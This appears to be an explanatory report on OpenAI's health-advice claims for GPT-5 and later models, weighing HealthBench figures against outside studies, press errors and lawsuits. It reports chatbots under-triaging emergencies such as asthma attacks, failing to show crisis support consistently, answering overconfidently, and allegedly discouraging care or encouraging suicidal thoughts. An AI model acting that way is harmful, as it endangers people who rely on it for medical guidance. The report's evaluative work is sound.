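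The three measures also make GPT-5's improvement look larger than it was on HealthBench Consensus as a whole. There, o3 fell 7.2 points short of a perfect score and gpt-5-thinking fell 4.3 points short, a reduction of about 40%. The improvement on the remaining Consensus criteria must therefore have been much less than eightfold. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini made each of the three errors more often than gpt-5-thinking (at rates of 3.8%, 1.4% and 0.5%) but had a better Consensus score, so it must have done better on other criteria.

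### What a rate of zero means

OpenAI wrote that its test no longer detected any global health errors by gpt-5-thinking. The model could still make errors that the test doesn't detect.

The number of conversations is one limit on how low a failure rate a test can establish. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a test with no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 ÷ n.

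The card's health section does not give the number of conversations used for this measure. The full test has 1,097 conversations on the global health theme, according to Inspect Evals, and this measure uses only some of them. Even with all 1,097, the true failure rate on questions of this kind could be as high as 0.27%. With 200 conversations, it could be as high as 1.5%.

The urgent errors probably come from the emergency-referral theme, which has 482 conversations. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that most physicians judged 139 of them to be emergencies, 180 to be emergencies only under certain conditions, and 134 not to be emergencies, while 29 had no single agreed category. If OpenAI used all 482 and tested each once, gpt-5-thinking's 0.4% would be about two bad replies, compared with about 16 for o3. A third bad reply would have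 reduced the improvement from roughly eightfold to between five- and sixfold. The results show that gpt-5-thinking made far fewer urgent errors than o3, but with so few failures the exact ratio is uncertain.

A different panel of doctors might also have identified failures where OpenAI's grader found none. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians judging earlier models' replies disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. The rate was between 19% and 30% for every group of criteria. The problem may be smaller for gpt-5-thinking, because physicians disagreed mostly about borderline replies and rarely about clearly good ones.

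The conversations are not a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT, so even a very large test of this kind could miss situations that come up in practice. A result of zero for global health errors covers only errors of that kind, so a reply could suit the user's country and still contain a wrong dose.

### Evidence from everyday use

In the launch post, OpenAI listed test scores, including the one for health, and then claimed that "those gains show up in everyday use". The closest evidence for this is a test in which the models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available, and a language model checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer replies with at least one major error than GPT-4o did, and that gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer than o3. In the post, OpenAI gave these figures as about 45% and 80% and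 left out the word "major".

These results are closer to real use than HealthBench, and they include a sizeable gain for the fast model. But they cover every subject people ask about, and OpenAI did not report health questions separately. Human reviewers agreed with the checking model on 75% of claims, although OpenAI said the model tended to catch more errors when they disagreed.

The reduction in factual errors also varied greatly between tests. Health hallucinations fell eightfold, but on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access, compared with 46% for o3.

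The card also reports a mental health finding outside its health section. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks trying to provoke harmful behaviour from gpt-5-thinking and judged it one of OpenAI's safest models overall. But the team found that the model could improve at detecting and responding to some situations where someone appears to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI said it had found the same weakness in its own tests of earlier models.

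## August 2025 to late 2026: responses from clinicians and journalists, and outside tests

On 12 August 2025, five days after the GPT-5 launch, James O'Donnell argued in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had begun telling people to use its models for health advice. He quoted Damien Williams, who raised the question of liability when that advice does harm. Patients can sue a doctor for malpractice, but it is much less clear what they can do about a chatbot whose maker says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

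O'Donnell's example of harm was a man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about replacing the salt in his diet. He had used a model older than GPT-5. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* quoted a caveat that nobody will ever know exactly what ChatGPT told him, because each reply is unique and depends on what the user typed before it. The case shows more about whether people act on ChatGPT's advice than about how often that advice is bad.

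OpenAI and its rivals had also largely stopped attaching warnings to health answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five developers 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

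The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share of replies with a warning also fell across OpenAI's other models, from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a warning in 80.7% of its mental health replies but only 0.3% of its replies about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues finished testing in April 2025, so they did not cover GPT-5, and they used the developers' APIs rather than the ChatGPT app.

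In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about errors and so increases use. He also thought it left users to judge the advice themselves. A model can omit the standard disclaimer and still tell people to go to hospital when they should, and that advice is closer to what HealthBench rewards.

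### Errors in press reports

Some coverage made the GPT-5 results sound more clinical than they were. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* (2025) reported that the accuracy of diagnoses had doubled, and called HealthBench "a diagnostic platform" of real-life scenarios. The HealthBench score had doubled, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for gpt-5-thinking, but it doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, since a reply can earn most of its rubric points without naming a disease.

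Global CIO's *OpenAI Releases Flagship AI Model GPT-5* swapped two of the hallucination rates, attributing GPT-4o's 15.8% to o3 and o3's 12.9% to GPT-4o. The error made o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, look less accurate than GPT-4o, and made GPT-5's improvement over o3 look tenfold rather than eightfold. HealthExec shortened Altman's livestream remarks and left out the name HealthBench, which made it seem that the 250 physicians who had helped build the test had helped create GPT-5.

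### Outside tests of GPT-5

Bilgili and Brat, two doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tried GPT-5 because of Altman's presentation. In *Is More Thinking Always Better?* (2025), they compared its answers with GPT-4's in seven emergency surgery scenarios in which a patient questions a surgeon. Both models averaged about 69 words per answer. GPT-4 used more than twice as many empathetic phrases, while GPT-5 gave more detail about procedures. For instance, GPT-5 told a woman worried about her weight how a surgeon would adjust the instruments.

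GPT-5 also answered more confidently than GPT-4, sometimes wrongly. When asked whether the surgeon would use mesh, GPT-5 replied that the surgeon would not unless absolutely necessary, which is not how many surgeons practise. GPT-4 said it depended on the case. OpenAI had said at the launch that GPT-5 would fit its answers to the user's knowledge, but when a patient's questions suggested limited understanding of medicine, GPT-5 wrote of "minimally invasive incisions for optimal access", while GPT-4 wrote of "a few small cuts".

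The extra detail is consistent with OpenAI's figures, since HealthBench rewards completeness. The other two answers are counterexamples to the launch claims, but Bilgili and Brat called their test "very unquantified", and seven scenarios are too few to show how common such answers are. Their overall view was favourable, and they thought GPT-5 often gave strong, reassuring answers for a tool not built specifically for healthcare.

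fertrevino (2025), a user of the forum Hacker News, ran GPT-5 on Stanford's MedHELM tests and reported in *From GPT-4 to GPT-5* that it did slightly worse than GPT-4-era models. In one reader's breakdown, GPT-5 did better on factual recall and reasoning, and modestly better on avoiding hallucinations, but worse on health record queries, questions answered from research evidence and a test of racial bias.

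HealthBench barely tests database queries, so GPT-5 could have become worse at them and better at answering patients. Another reader objected that the write-up did not state the reasoning effort setting. This is a serious omission because a low setting could explain some of the regression.

Academic researchers mostly used exams. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* covers a 2024 American exam in periodontology, the treatment of gum disease. *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* covers a Japanese board exam. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) is closer to how people use ChatGPT because it consists of long medical conversations. Human evaluators judged whether each answer met a set criterion.

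| Test | GPT-5 (%) | Earlier OpenAI models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Periodontology exam, 331 questions | 84.3 | GPT-4: 82.8 |
| Oral radiology exam, 149 questions | 76.5 | GPT-4: 67.8 |
| MedMT-Bench, high reasoning effort | 59.8 | GPT-4.1: 38.8; GPT-4o: 31.5 |

On the periodontology exam, GPT-5 answered five more questions correctly than GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. On the radiology exam, most of the gain came from one question format, where GPT-5 answered 32 of 41 correctly and GPT-4 answered 21. Other tests showed larger gains. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4's score of 78.8% on a 2021 exam but still needed expert oversight. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 at high effort scored 96.5%, a result that *Capabilities of GPT-5 across critical domains* (2025) describes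 as significantly above GPT-4.

The MedMT-Bench result is the best outside support for OpenAI's figures. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 28 percentage points, compared with 35 on HealthBench, and OpenAI neither wrote the test nor supplied the grader. GPT-5 also failed about 40% of the time.

Singhal said in *OpenAI’s Karan Singhal on How He’s Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements* that the GPT-5 family was OpenAI's first to be trained at every stage of development to give better health advice. This may explain why GPT-5 improved more in conversation than on some exams, since such training would probably improve a model's replies to patients more than its recall of exam facts, where GPT-4 had less room to improve.

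### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users connect their medical records. Singhal said at a press preview that the company had been laying the groundwork for about two years, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well the service judged urgency.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 replies from ChatGPT Health. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to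 choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health gave 64 replies about two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of them (51.6%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of these 33 errors, 28 were about asthma. One asthma reply identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. None of a further 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection underestimated the urgency.

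ChatGPT Health also failed to offer crisis support consistently. A 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A suicide helpline banner appeared in all 16 replies when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when he added normal blood results. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Microsoft's testers had reported a related weakness in gpt-5-thinking at the GPT-5 launch.

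Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* contained new mistakes about these numbers. Futurism reported that ChatGPT Health sent 64% of people who did not need immediate care to the emergency room. ChatGPT Health sent none of them there; it mostly told them to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home. Futurism also wrote that reassurance from friends or family made ChatGPT Health almost 12 times more likely to play symptoms down. That figure, 11.7, is an odds ratio for any change of advice in borderline cases. The share of replies that changed rose about fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, and only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

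ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini thinking, a small model in the GPT-5 family, so the test did not cover gpt-5-thinking or gpt-5-main. In August, OpenAI had reported an urgent error rate of 1.4% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. That figure and the 51.6% can both be right, because OpenAI averaged over many kinds of conversation, while most of the Mount Sinai errors came from one asthma scenario in which the danger depended on how the illness was progressing. The test shows that a model with a low average error rate can still be wrong nearly every time in a particular situation.

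*ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people use the service. The spokesperson said the service was designed for follow-up questions rather than a single answer, that only a limited number of people had access, and that OpenAI was still working on safety. John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health, thought a company should run a controlled trial before releasing such a tool. Ethan Goh said that chatbots could often give safe health advice, but that it was not a substitute for a physician's.

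In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested part of OpenAI's objection. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In an asthma scenario of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 replies when it had to choose a lettered option and in 25 of 25 when it could answer freely.

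The opposite happened with the four original emergency vignettes, where six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of replies to the exact Mount Sinai prompt and in 50% of free-text replies to a natural-sounding message. All of those free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many free-text replies also told patients to go to hospital if another sign appeared.

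OpenAI was therefore right that the answer format matters, but free text did not consistently improve the results. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health should ask users questions and use their replies, but neither team let a model do this.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health itself made only one error on the basic version of the four vignettes. Luck seems to have played a part, because one of the three it got right was the symptoms-only asthma case, and the Mount Sinai team found that it got the other 15 variations of that case wrong.

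### What happens when people use a chatbot

An Oxford study tested how people use a model's advice to decide what to do, which HealthBench leaves out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, one of two models from other companies, or a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

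GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario directly. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% of its conversations, and users often did not include the right suggestion in their final answer. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

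The participants did not use o3, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, so the study cannot refute OpenAI's claims about those models. OpenAI made a similar point about an earlier study. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the company said that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since corrected some of the problems. If GPT-5 asks more questions, as OpenAI said it would, users should leave out fewer details. The extra questions would help less when users receive a good suggestion and don't act on it.

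Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted how people would do. Language models also wrote most of HealthBench's conversations, so the benchmark may be an equally weak guide to real use.

### OpenAI's health claims in 2026

By early 2026 others were describing OpenAI's products in stronger terms than the company had used for GPT-5. The Cognitive Revolution, in the show notes for its interview with Singhal, credited ChatGPT Health with "attending-physician-level performance", the level of a fully qualified hospital doctor. OpenAI itself still said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment.

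In April, OpenAI extended its comparisons with doctors by releasing HealthBench Professional, which tests work that clinicians do. According to Onyeije (2026), a set of teaching slides for healthcare staff, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored above the physician baseline, with its largest gains in documentation and research. Onyeije warns that the test leaves out work inside electronic records systems and says hospitals should run their own evaluations before using the product.

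In June, OpenAI said physicians had rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, its fast model for free users, above replies written by other physicians. The physicians who wrote replies had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing them on accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. The panel found fewer failures in the model's replies than in the physicians', such as missing warning signs or not asking necessary questions.

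This is stronger evidence than the May 2025 comparison, in which GPT-4.1 graded answers against rubrics, because here doctors judged whole answers. But OpenAI does not say whether the doctors knew which answers came from a model.

OpenAI also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. At the GPT-5 launch, it had given no separate figure for real health conversations. Automated monitors flag the problems, and they can miss errors or flag correct statements. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, for example, or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even 0.29% would mean millions of flagged responses.

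OpenAI released ChatGPT Health more widely in July, with GPT-5.5 for free users and GPT-5.6 for paying ones. Until then, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, had been reluctant to strongly recommend general chatbots to patients because they lacked patients' records and did not question them as a doctor would. He said in *ChatGPT Health* that the new service had addressed both concerns well.

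Wachter loaded his own records and asked whether he should take daily aspirin, a difficult question because he has had a brain bleed and has a low platelet count. The answer did not differ materially from what two expert physicians had told him. He said he would use the service as a patient, but that anyone with new chest pain, breathlessness or weakness on one side should get medical help at once. His test was small, covering only his own case, and as a doctor he knew what to ask. He also disclosed that OpenAI had shown interest in supporting a documentary based on his book. He wants independent assessment of such tools, modelled on the licensing and certification of physicians.

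The same week, Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI and Altman. He alleges that GPT-4o at times discouraged him from seeking care and that its advice to spend much of his time reclining led to a near-fatal blood clot in July 2025, before GPT-5 was released. Wachter considers it clinically dubious that the advice caused the clot. Winters wants a court to pause OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. In earlier lawsuits, bereaved families alleged that OpenAI's chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the company responded by promising parental controls and reminders to take breaks, according to Gizmodo.
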